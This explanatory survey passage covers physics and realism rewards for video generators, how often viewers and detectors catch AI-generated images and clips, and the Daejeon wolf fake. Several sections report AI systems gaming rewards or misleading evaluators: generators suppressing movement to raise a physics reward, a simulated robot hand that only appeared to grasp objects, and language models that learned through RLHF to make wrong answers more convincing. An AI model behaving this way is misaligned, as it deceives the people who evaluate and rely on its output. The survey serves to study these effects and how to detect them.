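A network that has watched a lot of real video could in principle judge scenes that nobody has simulated. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, use V-JEPA 2 in this way. The network takes eight frames of a generated clip and predicts the features of the next eight. Comparing its predictions $\hat{z}_k$ with the features $z_k$ of the frames the generator actually made gives a "surprise" score, averaged over all positions $k$ in the clip:

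$$\text{surprise}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\left(1-\cos(\hat{z}_k,z_k)\right)$$

Less surprising clips get a higher reward. Yuan and colleagues generate 16 clips and keep the least surprising one, without training the generator on the reward. They can also use the reward's gradient to steer each clip during generation.

Given three seconds of real video, the generator MAGI-1 scored 55.2 on Physics-IQ, the test that compares generated clips with footage of the real event. Choosing the best of 16 clips raised the score to 60.3, and adding steering raised it to 62.0. Steering without selection did not improve the score. When Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, selected the clip, the score was 54.4, slightly worse than choosing at random. The best result required generating 16 clips, each of which took five times as long with steering.

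Five people also compared clips made with and without the method. The table shows how often they preferred the clip made with selection and steering, leaving out ties. The second generator, vLDM, is a smaller diffusion model.

| Generator and test | Better physics | Better visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| vLDM, Physics-IQ | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| MAGI-1, Physics-IQ | 54.9% | 52.9% |
| vLDM, text prompts | 56.2% | 52.6% |
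| MAGI-1, text prompts | 59.3% | 57.2% |

The method won every comparison, but by small margins. With 198 judgements per generator on Physics-IQ, chance alone would move a figure by three or four points. Yuan and colleagues also report results that count each tie as half a win. This should bring every result closer to 50%, but the published figures are further from it (58.7% instead of 54.9% for MAGI-1's physics on Physics-IQ), so the size of the effect is unclear.

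Visual quality improved about as much as physics, which suggests the reward doesn't measure physics alone. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that surprise also reflects other properties of the picture. Their method still failed on sudden events, such as a balloon exploding when a lit match touches it. A balloon that stays intact may well be easier to predict.

On text prompts, the share of MAGI-1's clips that an automatic judge passed for physics rose from 25% to 33%, but the share it passed for following the prompt fell from 54% to 45%. People noticed almost no loss in prompt-following. The clips also scored higher for smoothness and for subject and background consistency, though less movement would also raise these scores. On Physics-IQ, the generated motion overlapped more with the real motion, so freezing the scene can't explain the gain there.

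### Subtracting the score for standing still

The most predictable clip is often one in which nothing moves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVXploreRL*, report that rewards of this kind tend to favour static, high-quality clips. They train a generator that shows what a robot will do when given a sequence of commands, and their version of V-JEPA 2 takes the same commands. This lets them ask it for a second prediction, in which the robot receives no movement commands. The corrected reward is

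$$r=-d(\text{clip},\text{predicted movement})+\lambda\,d(\text{clip},\text{predicted stillness})$$

where $d$ is the distance between features and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The invented numbers below show how it works when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Clip | Distance from predicted movement | Distance from stillness | Reward before correction | Reward after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
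| Arm moves, slightly blurred | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Arm stays still, sharp | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.38 | −0.33 |
| Arm swings too far | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.50 | −0.05 |

Before the correction, the motionless clip scores slightly higher than the others because it is sharp. Afterwards it scores lowest, but the clip in which the arm swings too far scores highest. The correction can replace a bias towards stillness with one towards exaggerated movement. Keeping $\lambda$ below 1 limits this problem, because no clip can then score higher than one that matches the predicted movement exactly. This follows from the triangle inequality, since a clip's distance from stillness can't exceed its distance from the predicted movement plus the distance between the two predictions. Exaggerated clips can still score highest among those that don't match exactly, which in practice is nearly all clips.

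Training with the full set of rewards brought the robot's movement closer to real recordings. Optical flow error fell from 0.346 to 0.306 on one collection of robot videos and from 0.252 to 0.227 on another. A generator that had learned to freeze the arm would be unlikely to improve on this measure. But Wang and colleagues also rewarded direct similarity to real footage, so these gains can't be attributed to the correction alone. The correction also needs a command that developers can set to zero, and an ordinary text prompt has no obvious equivalent.

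### Putting the body in a simulator

Human movement is harder to describe with a single equation than a falling ball. The reward in *PhyMotion* starts with a network that estimates the three-dimensional pose of the person in every frame. A program transfers these poses to a virtual body with realistic masses and joints in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and calculates three scores from 0 to 1:

- The movement score falls if joints turn too fast or bend too far, or if body parts pass through each other.
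- The contact score falls if feet slide, sink into the ground or float, or if the body is off balance.
- The force score falls if the movement would need implausibly strong joints, too much force from the ground or too much effort.

The reward is the average of the three. It agreed with people's choices between clips about 80% of the time, compared with 50% to 66% for most existing scores.

Training Causal Forcing on this reward raised its Elo rating in human comparisons from 1553 to 1621, equivalent to beating the original about 60% of the time. People also rated the tuned generator slightly above Wan2.2, a model about ten times its size. They did not compare the tuned generator with the version trained on VideoAlign-MQ, so it is unclear from these ratings whether the simulator is a better reward than a learned quality score.

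Training on the average of all three reward components worked better than training on any one alone, just as mixing rewards helped image generators. The model trained on the average scored 4.12 on VideoPhy, a separate measure of physics, while those trained on a single component scored between 3.74 and 3.91. The base model scored 4.06 in the main comparison, so training on any one component alone may have made the physics worse.

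However, the simulator reward suppressed movement much more than the learned quality reward did.

| Generator | Reward | Dynamic Degree before | Dynamic Degree after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Forcing | VideoAlign-MQ | 0.631 | 0.570 |
| Causal Forcing | Simulator | 0.631 | 0.411 |
| FastWan | Simulator | 0.928 | 0.420 |

The scoring rules may explain this. A person standing still has no fast-moving joints or sliding feet and needs little effort. The balance rule requires the body's centre of mass to stay above the feet that are on the ground, so it penalises even ordinary walking, in which the centre of mass is outside the supporting foot for much of each step.

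Some of the lost movement was probably jitter. To check whether the generator was avoiding difficult actions, the researchers had Gemini judge whether each clip showed the action in its prompt. After training, the share that showed it fully rose from 13.9% to 21.5%, and the share that didn't show it at all fell from 45.7% to 42.3%. In a separate test, three people judged the pace of 500 clips. They found 8% too slow after training, up from 3%, and 4% too fast, down from 10%.

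These results are evidence against the idea that the generator's reward rose mainly because it produced less movement, but they cover only Causal Forcing. FastWan's Dynamic Degree fell by more than half. The researchers also found individual clips in which the tuned generator suppressed movement or simplified a difficult action, and they describe the suppression as reward hacking.

### What the estimators miss

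A physics reward can correct errors that break its rules if the pose estimator recovers the poses in the clip correctly. The estimator always outputs a body with the normal number of limbs, so it could represent a person with three arms as a body with two, and the reward would miss the error.

The researchers tested this with 50 badly distorted clips and 50 clean ones. Their reward usually scored the clean clips higher (AUC 0.91, versus 0.73 for VideoAlign-MQ). Distorted bodies seem to disturb the recovered movement enough to lower the score. In another test, they scored known human movements directly, then rendered them as video, recovered the poses and scored them again. The two sets of scores ranked the movements similarly, with a correlation of 0.87.

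The pose estimator is therefore fairly reliable on ordinary errors, but training is a harder test. If a certain kind of blur made the network estimate a steady foot when the foot in the video was sliding, the generator could get more reward by adding that blur. Optical flow estimates have the same weakness because they also come from a network.

Even a perfect estimator can't correct a missing or mistaken rule. The simulator in *PhyMotion* assumes flat ground, so it gave recordings of real people climbing stairs an average contact score of 0.75. Adding the stairs to the simulator raised this to 0.90. The reward also ignores the objects people handle, so a video of someone lifting a box would get the same score if the box passed through their hands.

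## Whether viewers are fooled, and whether training for plausibility is the cause

A clip in which a box passes through someone's hands fools viewers only if they miss the fault. Experiments can measure how often viewers mistake generated clips for real ones. But testing whether training on a realism reward makes this more common requires comparing generators that differ only in that training. Viewer tests usually compare finished generators, so they mainly show how often viewers are fooled.

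### How often people recognise a generated clip

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 short, silent clips, half of them real. Google's Veo 3 made six clips from text alone, LTX Video made six by animating still pictures, and Wan VACE made six by extending real footage beyond the edges of its frame. The viewers had no professional experience with AI or video, and they could replay a clip before labelling it. They labelled the animated pictures correctly 79% of the time, the extended footage 49%, the text-to-video clips 43% and the real footage 64%. Technique alone may not explain these differences, because each technique used a different generator and contributed only six clips.

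Viewers correctly called Veo 3's clips generated 43% of the time. That score can't be judged alone, because a viewer who called every clip generated would score 100%. The same viewers called real clips generated 36% of the time, and the two rates would have been equal if they had been unable to tell the clips apart. The gap of 7 percentage points suggests that the clips gave them a little evidence, even though 43% is below the 50% expected from a coin flip.

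The same correction applies to *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips of one person speaking. They recognised 52.6% of the clips from seven recent generators as generated, and mistook 24% of the matching real clips for generated ones. Chance was therefore 24%, so 52.6% is well above it, although Shykula and colleagues describe that score as barely above chance. People did perform at about chance on one generator, LTX 2.3, when it started from the first frame of a real video. They called those clips generated 25.2% of the time.

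Two other experiments covered a wider range of scenes. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 US adults on everyday scenes about health, the environment and entertainment. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 people on physical events and stock footage, half of it recreated by Veo 3.1. The table compares the results.

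| Test | Generated clips called generated | Real clips called generated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, text-to-video | 43% | 36% | 7 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, animated pictures | 79% | 36% | 43 |
| Shykula and colleagues, all generators | 53% | 24% | 29 |
| Xue and colleagues | 62% | 37% | 25 |
| Shi and colleagues | 64% | 31% | 33 |

Xue and colleagues' viewers recognised more of the generated clips than Shykula and colleagues' viewers did, but were slightly worse at telling real clips from generated ones. Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers labelled only about 47% of all clips as generated, although the researchers conclude that these viewers leaned towards assuming clips were synthetic. They did, however, label real nature footage as generated about half the time.

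Errors on real footage also depend on what people have just seen and been asked. In *Seeing is not believing*, a study of 100 people, those who first watched clearly labelled AI videos reported more doubt about the human-made videos that followed. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers of an unaltered video said it had been digitally altered. As people grow more suspicious, they will catch more generated clips but also wrongly reject more real ones, without getting better at telling the two apart.

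The format of the test matters as well. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell two kinds of clip apart as

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of generated clips that a viewer calls generated, $F$ is the share of real clips that the viewer calls generated, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A viewer with no ability has a $d'$ of 0. Xue and colleagues' participants averaged 0.66. An unbiased viewer with that ability would be right about 63% of the time on single clips, but about 68% of the time when choosing between a real clip and a generated one. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers made this second kind of choice and reliably picked out the synthetic clip.

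People may also catch clips that fool a vision-language judge. In *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ten people told real clips from generated ones with 87.5% accuracy, compared with 71% for Gemini 3 Pro. The clips were close-ups of activities such as cutting and tapping, with sound where available. The exact human figure is hard to interpret because the paper's description implies that half the clips were real, which would make the F1 scores published beside it impossible. Still, a generator that fools a model such as GPT-5, as the one in RealGen did, does not necessarily fool people.

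### Certainty and willingness to share

Xue and colleagues asked people how sure they were of each label and how likely they would be to share the clip with family or friends. They measured overconfidence on each judgement by subtracting the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from the stated certainty. Average overconfidence was close to zero, but more overconfident people were more willing to share. An increase of one standard deviation in overconfidence went with a third of a point more willingness to share on a seven-point scale.

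When people were overly certain, they were more willing to share clips they took for human-made and less willing to share clips they took for AI-generated. The main worry is therefore people who are sure that a generated clip is real. The study can't show that certainty affects willingness to share, because people answered both questions about the same clip within moments. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which could explain part of the link.

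The quarter of participants with the lowest scores got 45% right but had expected 59%, while the top quarter got 82% right and had expected 64%. Much of the gap between the groups' scores is probably luck, which nobody could have predicted before the test, because each person judged only 18 clips. If everyone had the same ability, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual standard deviation was 14. The worst viewers may therefore judge their own ability better than these figures suggest.

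### What viewers look at

Shi and colleagues recorded where their 40 viewers looked. Each person first watched 20 five-second clips to describe them, then 20 others to judge whether they were AI-generated. Viewers judged correctly 66.4% of the time. They did better on physical events (70.8%) than on professional stock footage (62.0%), though with 40 people that difference could be due to chance.

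When the viewers described their strategies afterwards, 25 said they had looked for specific violations of physical rules. The other 15 had relied on a general impression, such as that textures looked artificial or that "everything looks too perfect". A reward that removes glossy skin and adds small imperfections would mainly defeat the second strategy. Looking for physical violations would still work if the viewer looked in the right place.

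Viewers often didn't look at the errors in generated clips. In one clip, an orange ball rolled quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turned from green to brown. People who thought the clip was real had looked more at other parts of the picture. In another, a burning stick popped a balloon while the apparatus holding the stick changed and a second stick appeared. People who only had to describe the clip mostly watched the balloon, while those looking for signs of AI paid more attention to the apparatus. Everyday viewers are more like the people who only had to describe the clip.

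Viewers may judge clips more accurately after a second viewing. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), another 40 people watched each clip twice before judging it and were right 78.4% of the time. One clip showed juice pouring from a glass dispenser while the level in the dispenser stayed the same. On the first viewing people watched the stream, and on the second they looked more at the level. The two studies used different people and only some of the same scenes, so the second viewing may not be the only reason for the higher score.

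### Shadows and reflections

People miss some errors even when they have unlimited time and are shown where to look. For *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (2019), Nightingale, Wade and colleagues showed 102 people computer-generated city scenes lit by a single source. In half of the scenes, one lamppost had a shadow cast by a light in a different position. The researchers highlighted that lamppost and asked whether its shadow matched the others.

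Viewers could have used geometry to check the shadows. Light travels in straight lines, so a line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads to the light source. In a picture with one light source, all such lines meet at a single point, and a line from an inconsistent shadow misses it. Yet people identified only 46% of the inconsistent shadows and called 25% of the correct ones inconsistent. In another experiment, 114 people could scroll through eleven versions of a scene to find the correct shadow. They chose it 25% of the time, compared with the 9% expected from guessing.

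People notice large lighting inconsistencies much more reliably than small ones. Farid and Bravo (2010) tested observers with simple geometric shapes. According to Nightingale and colleagues in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, the observers noticed almost every case in which shadows ran in opposite directions, but did only slightly better than chance when the two lights were on the same side of the room. Earlier experiments had found that people quickly spot one cube lit from a different direction among others, but Nightingale and colleagues cite Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2005) among the evidence that the ability to judge lighting generally doesn't extend to more complex scenes.

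Nightingale and colleagues found similar results for reflections. Participants detected larger errors more easily but performed poorly overall. People also misjudge how mirrors work. When researchers asked where someone walking parallel to a wall would first see themselves in a mirror on it, people consistently chose a point before the mirror's edge, where this is impossible.

Viewers may miss shadow errors because the visual system largely ignores shadows so that it can recognise objects in any light. This fits the finding that people take longer to notice a changed shadow than a changed object. The experiments used still scenes with errors that researchers had inserted, and AI generators may make different ones. But the experiments do show that a picture can contain enough information to prove it false without the average viewer noticing.

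### What votes can and cannot penalise

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns votes into scores, makes the consequence for training easy to calculate. Suppose voters compare two pictures that differ in a single shadow, one right and one wrong. A share $p$ of voters notice the error and choose the correct picture, and the rest choose at random. The correct picture then wins $p+(1-p)/2$ of the votes, and the difference in fitted scores is

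$$r_{\text{correct}}-r_{\text{wrong}}=\ln\frac{1+p}{1-p}$$

If 90% of voters notice the error, it lowers the score by 2.9 points. If 20% notice it, the score drops by 0.4, the same as for any change of style that loses a vote by 60 to 40. If nobody notices it, the score doesn't change, and an image with a wrong shadow but slightly prettier light scores higher than one with the correct shadow.

Collecting more votes doesn't change this, because the difference depends on the share of voters who notice the error. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* reports a similar limit from 960 judgements of real and manipulated videos. Pooling the judgements made the results more stable but couldn't detect manipulations that most crowd workers missed.

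An error that nobody sees isn't rewarded either, so this reward gives the generator no reason to draw shadows wrongly. The incentive to deceive comes from errors that people sometimes see. In the example, correcting an obvious error gains 2.9 points, while making it subtle enough that only 20% of voters notice gains 2.5. If hiding the error is easier to learn than fixing it, the generator may well learn to hide it first.

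Better conditions for the judges would reduce the problem. They could notice the juice level on a second viewing, and the experts in Physion-Eval used slow motion. Judges would need more help with shadows, such as software that draws the lines.

### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

The clearest early case of a model learning to hide a failure from human judges comes from simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people choose the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour, fitted a preference model to those choices, and trained the agent on that model. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

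OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

This is good evidence about the cause, although it is a single case without published figures. The agent started with random behaviour and had no recordings to imitate, so it must have learned the trick from the reward. The researchers also removed the trick by improving what the evaluators could see, which points to the same cause.

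Unlike this robot, a video generator has already learned to imitate real footage before reward training begins. It also has no simulated hand whose grip a researcher could check, so all the evidence of an error has to be in the clip.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect in text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. In one version of the experiment, the reward came from a model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, with the story in front of them. They didn't know whether the argument came from the model before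 or after training.

Training raised people's approval rate for the model's answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the share of answers that were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before and 70.2% after. The trained model selected or invented evidence to support its answers. In a programming version of the experiment, which rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, people's acceptance rate for faulty programs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

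In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found serious problems. The reward model never received the story, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The model being trained received only the first few hundred words of a story that usually ran to several thousand. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified about 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question.

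They then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, a newer language model, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They repaired only one of the three versions and did not repeat the test with people, so it is unclear whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

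Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

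Both results make sense if this kind of training teaches a model to persuade when neither it nor the judge can tell what is correct, and to be accurate when both can. Video generation probably includes both situations. A reward model can detect a third arm, and a good generator can draw a person with two, but both may be unable to work out where a shadow should fall. A generator trained on votes might therefore get arms right and make its wrong shadows look natural. This is an inference from results on text, and none of these experiments has shown it for video.

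### Other reasons a clip may pass as real

A generator can fool people without being trained on a reward, because its first stage of training already teaches it to imitate real footage. More data and larger models can improve the imitation. If viewers mistake more generated clips for real ones each year, that improvement alone might explain it.

The starting material can also make a large difference. In Shykula and colleagues' study, viewers recognised 45.4% of LTX 2.3's clips as generated when the model started from text, but only 25.2% when it started from a real frame. The figure fell from 52.1% to 33.6% for Wan 2.2, but rose slightly for HunyuanVideo 1.5, from 42.7% to 46.0%. A real first frame already contains a convincing face and room, so the generator only has to animate them.

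*Impact of Encoding on Perceived Quality and Authenticity of GenAI Videos* reports that compressing 200 real and generated clips to different degrees changed how authentic people found them, and that the effect depended on the clips' content. If a test compresses one generator's clips more than another's, the difference in compression could therefore be mistaken for a difference in realism.

If training for human approval were the main reason people are fooled, we might expect the generators people like best to fool them most often. Shykula and colleagues list each generator's rating from a public leaderboard where people vote between clips. The table shows these ratings beside the answers that viewers in their study gave for clips made from text.

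| Generator | Leaderboard rating | Clips that viewers recognised as generated |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 1,221 | 76.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,213 | 47.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | 1,212 | 58.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | 1,185 | 75.2% |
| LTX 2.3 | 1,120 | 45.4% |
| Wan 2.2 | 1,106 | 52.1% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 1,016 | 42.7% |

People recognised clips from the best-liked generator as generated most often and clips from the least-liked one least often, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between rating and recognition. With only seven generators and about a hundred answers for each, this could be due to chance. The leaderboard also covers all kinds of scenes, while the test used only people speaking, and a high rating isn't evidence of how a developer trained the generator. Still, these figures don't support the idea that clips people like are harder to recognise.

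Reward training has often made images look less real. Training on preference and aesthetic scores, for example, produced over-saturated colours and cartoon-like drawings. But people found images from the generators tuned on Fréchet distance, and from the photo enlarger tuned to avoid local defects, more realistic than those from the untuned versions. So a reward can increase perceptual realism, but these comparisons didn't test whether viewers would mistake a single picture for a photograph.

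A generator trained to fool automatic detectors won't necessarily fool people. Several detectors did fairly well at spotting LTX 2.3 clips that started from a real frame, though people couldn't tell these clips from real footage. Most of the detectors tended to rate Grok Imagine clips as more real than actual footage, but people recognised three quarters of those clips as generated. The detectors had been trained on older face-swap videos, so newer detectors might agree better with people.

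### The missing experiment

A direct test would train four copies of one base model, one each on a preference score, a detector, the faults that viewers notice and a physics reward. A fifth copy would get the same amount of fine-tuning on real video without a reward, because the extra data might improve realism by itself. All the copies would use the same prompts, starting frames, resolution and compression.

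Ordinary viewers would then label clips one at a time as real or generated, with equal numbers of each. Trained annotators would separately search the same clips for physical errors, using slow motion and software that checks shadows and reflections. They wouldn't know which clips were real, so the errors they reported in real clips would show how often they find faults that aren't there.

Both measurements are needed because a clip can become more convincing for opposite reasons. In the invented numbers below, viewers always accept 75% of clips without faults.

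| Generator | Clips with a fault | Faulty clips that viewers accept as real | All clips that viewers accept | Clips that are faulty and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 40% | 47% | 32% |
| After a reward that hides faults | 80% | 60% | 63% | 48% |
| After a reward that removes faults | 34% | 40% | 63% | 14% |

The two trained generators fool viewers equally often, so a test of viewers alone wouldn't show a difference between them. However, the first makes more than three times as many convincing but impossible clips as the second. The acceptance rate for faulty clips corresponds to the rate at which Wen and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers.

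Such an experiment would be feasible. Each generator would need about 385 independent judgements to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of clips that viewers recognise as generated. Judgements of the same clip or by the same person aren't independent, so the true number would be several times larger, but Xue and colleagues collected more than 17,000.

Existing studies supply parts of the design. Physion-Eval tested both experts and ordinary viewers, but only on finished generators. PhyMotion had people compare a generator's clips from before and after training, but asked them about bodies and movement rather than whether a clip was real.

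*Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs* comes close to providing a reward based on the cues viewers themselves use. Annotators marked where and when they noticed signs of AI in 3,300 generated clips. A reward model trained on their 4,300 notes reproduced human judgements much better than GPT-5 did. Training on this reward would push a generator to remove the faults that people notice, but not the ones they miss.

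The second gaze study suggests another possible reward. Fifty more people watched clips from five generators, and a program predicted from their eye movements, with 71.3% accuracy, whether they would rate a clip as realistic. Shi and colleagues gave a generated clip the highest realism rating, five out of five, whenever a viewer took it for real. That is reasonable for measuring perceptual realism, but if the rating were used as a training reward, the juice dispenser clip would get the top score from any viewer who didn't notice the juice level.

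## What realism training means for deceptive images and video

On 8 April 2026 a young wolf named Neukgu dug out of a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea. A photograph soon circulated that seemed to show it trotting through a nearby intersection. The city texted residents that the wolf had headed that way. The Asia Business Daily's *I Did It for Fun* reports that officials used the picture in briefings and that search teams moved from the hills near the zoo to another district.

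Police allege that a man in his 40s used ChatGPT to add the wolf to a photo of a street and then posted the picture in a company group chat, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Major media outlets also shared it. The news agency AFP redistributed the picture but later withdrew it, and its own analysis confirmed that the image was fake, according to The Peninsula's *S. Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026).

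Police found the suspect by comparing the picture with security camera footage from around the zoo, then checked his record of AI use and uploads. He reportedly told them he had done it for fun. Police said the image delayed the capture by "as many as nine days". The wolf was free for nine days in total, so this is an upper limit, and the wolf also slipped away after several other sightings.

### Who deceives

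The man in Daejeon is accused of presenting an invented scene as real. ChatGPT only made the picture look like a photograph. A generator trained to imitate photographs produces that look whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

Someone may also deceive others with an image that another person made. In January 2026, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, a fake photo of him in custody spread around the world. PolitiFact reported that its maker had said on X that he created it with AI. Others passed such pictures on as real, and Misbar (2026) found that well-known accounts, including that of the mayor of Coral Gables, Florida, shared them within two hours.

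AI labels often get lost in the same way. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced a clip said to show Hurricane Polo from a plane window to an Instagram account labelled as AI-generated, which had posted it eleven months before it circulated as hurricane footage. Lead Stories also found that early copies of a clip of a ship under a giant wave carried AI labels.

There is no public evidence that a realism reward made any of these fakes more convincing. But if a reward does make output look more real, more pictures could pass as records of real events once somebody removes the label.

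### Detectors on current generators

AI-image detectors rely on traces such as unusual noise. Training can reduce these traces, as RealGen did by using detectors as rewards, and they also change with each new generator. For *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, and matched them by topic with the same number of real images. They first tested 15 detectors as their developers published them. Accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 55.4%, when guessing would give 50%, and three detectors each caught at most one in 500 generated images.

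Most of the detectors barely separated generated images from real ones, so a different cut-off between "real" and "generated" would not have made them reliable. Effort, the detector used as an outside check on RealGen, caught only 9.3% of the generated images. A good score from Effort is therefore weak evidence that a picture has no traces of generation left.

The usual reply is that developers can retrain detectors on new output. Ding and colleagues retrained detectors on 5% of their images, then tested them on the rest and on two other recent collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37. The table gives the accuracy of five of the retrained detectors, including MAFDNet, which Ding and colleagues designed.

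| Detector | As published | Retrained | Retrained, on DailyBench | Retrained, on Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND (2020) | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| Effort (2025) | 47.6% | 70.3% | 53.3% | 58.4% |
| AIDE (2025) | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| LTD (2026) | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| MAFDNet (2026) | – | 88.5% | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Retraining a detector works on generators it has seen. After retraining, AIDE caught 88% of generated images, up from 0.1%. Convincing images can also still carry strong traces of how they were made. MAFDNet separated the output of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 from real images almost perfectly, although the generated images came from an older benchmark with its own prompts, which may have made them easier to spot.

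Much of the gain disappeared on the other two collections. Many of the errors there were on real photographs, and the retrained LTD labelled 90% of DailyBench's real images as generated. The detectors had evidently learned, in part, what the images in one collection look like. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a smaller test with two recent generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. Four detectors that had scored 91% to 98% on older benchmarks scored 57% to 83% in this test, and one labelled 81% of the real photographs of natural scenes and faces as generated.

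Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*. They made slight changes to DINOv3, a general vision network, and kept the version that did best on an outside collection. On 14 generators absent from its training, the detector had an average AUC of 97.4 out of 100, so it nearly always ranked a generated image as more likely to be fake than a real one.

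When a detector ranks images well, the user must still choose a cut-off, and the right one may differ for a new generator. *REALIS* warns that detectors can have a respectable AUC and still miss most images from some generators at the default cut-off. Average AUC also fell on distorted copies, from 0.87 to 0.65 for detectors tuned for that benchmark and from 0.72 to 0.54 for off-the-shelf detectors.

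The best evidence from real use comes from X, where volunteers attach Community Notes to misleading posts. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested six detectors on about 10,900 AI images from such posts and as many real images that had appeared with false captions. One of them, RINE, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. False alarms stayed fairly stable, so the newer images were harder to detect.

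The most accurate system in that test, the general vision-language model GPT-5-mini, caught 55% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. If a platform ran it on 10,000 uploads, of which 100 were AI images, it would catch 55 of those and flag 1,485 real images, so about 96% of its flags would be wrong. A detector like this can help a fact-checker who already has doubts about an image, but it can't screen everything people post.

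Retraining also takes time, and a picture does its harm early. On X, the typical AI image waited 11.7 hours for its first note.

### Following shadows back to the light

In physical forensics, analysts look for errors in the scene instead of traces in the pixels. In the shadow check, they draw a line through the tip of each object and the tip of its shadow. If a single light cast all the shadows, the lines must meet at the light's position in the image, which may lie outside the frame.

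In this example, positions are in pixels across and up from the bottom-left corner. One post has its tip at (300, 500) and its shadow's tip at (150, 300). A second has its tip at (700, 600) and its shadow's tip at (800, 300). The lines from each shadow's tip through its post's tip meet at (600, 900), so the light must be there. A third post has its tip at (500, 400). The line from the light through that tip continues down to (480, 300), where the post's shadow could end. If the picture instead shows the shadow ending at (400, 300), the line from there through the post's tip passes through (600, 500), which is 400 pixels below the light, so one light can't have cast all three shadows.

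When the sun is behind the camera, the lines meet beyond the shadows, at the point directly opposite the sun. Soft or ragged shadows are harder to use because the matching point is uncertain. For each one, the analyst draws a wedge covering every plausible match, then looks for a region that all the wedges share. With only a few vague shadows, the wedges may be so wide that almost any picture passes the test.

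Similar rules apply to perspective and reflections. The edges of a straight road and the rows of windows beside it should point to the same vanishing point. Lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror should also converge on a single point. Viewers judge shadows and reflections badly by eye, but they can check them with only a ruler.

Generators have broken these geometric rules often enough for a program to detect their images. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023), Sarkar and colleagues selected generated images that had fooled a simple classifier based on pixel traces. Other classifiers, given only the lines, the perspective or the positions of objects and shadows, still identified the images reliably. Image generators have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

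More recently, the experts in Physion-Eval found faults in the motion of most clips from every generator they tested. Fact-checkers also use such faults. A commercial detector gave only a 73.1% chance that a clip of an airplane spinning on a runway was AI-generated, but Lead Stories also noticed that workers seemed to be run over by the plane and emerged unharmed moments later.

An impossible shadow is strong evidence that a picture is fake, but a fake may also pass this check. The Daejeon picture started from a photo of a real street, so most of its perspective could have been correct, and a wolf crossing a road breaks no law of optics. Analysts can't count on finding a seam around the animal either. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that AI editors redraw the whole image instead of pasting in a piece. If physics rewards improve, generators will also make fewer of the errors that these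 checks detect, and a physically correct video can still show something that never happened.

### Signed photographs

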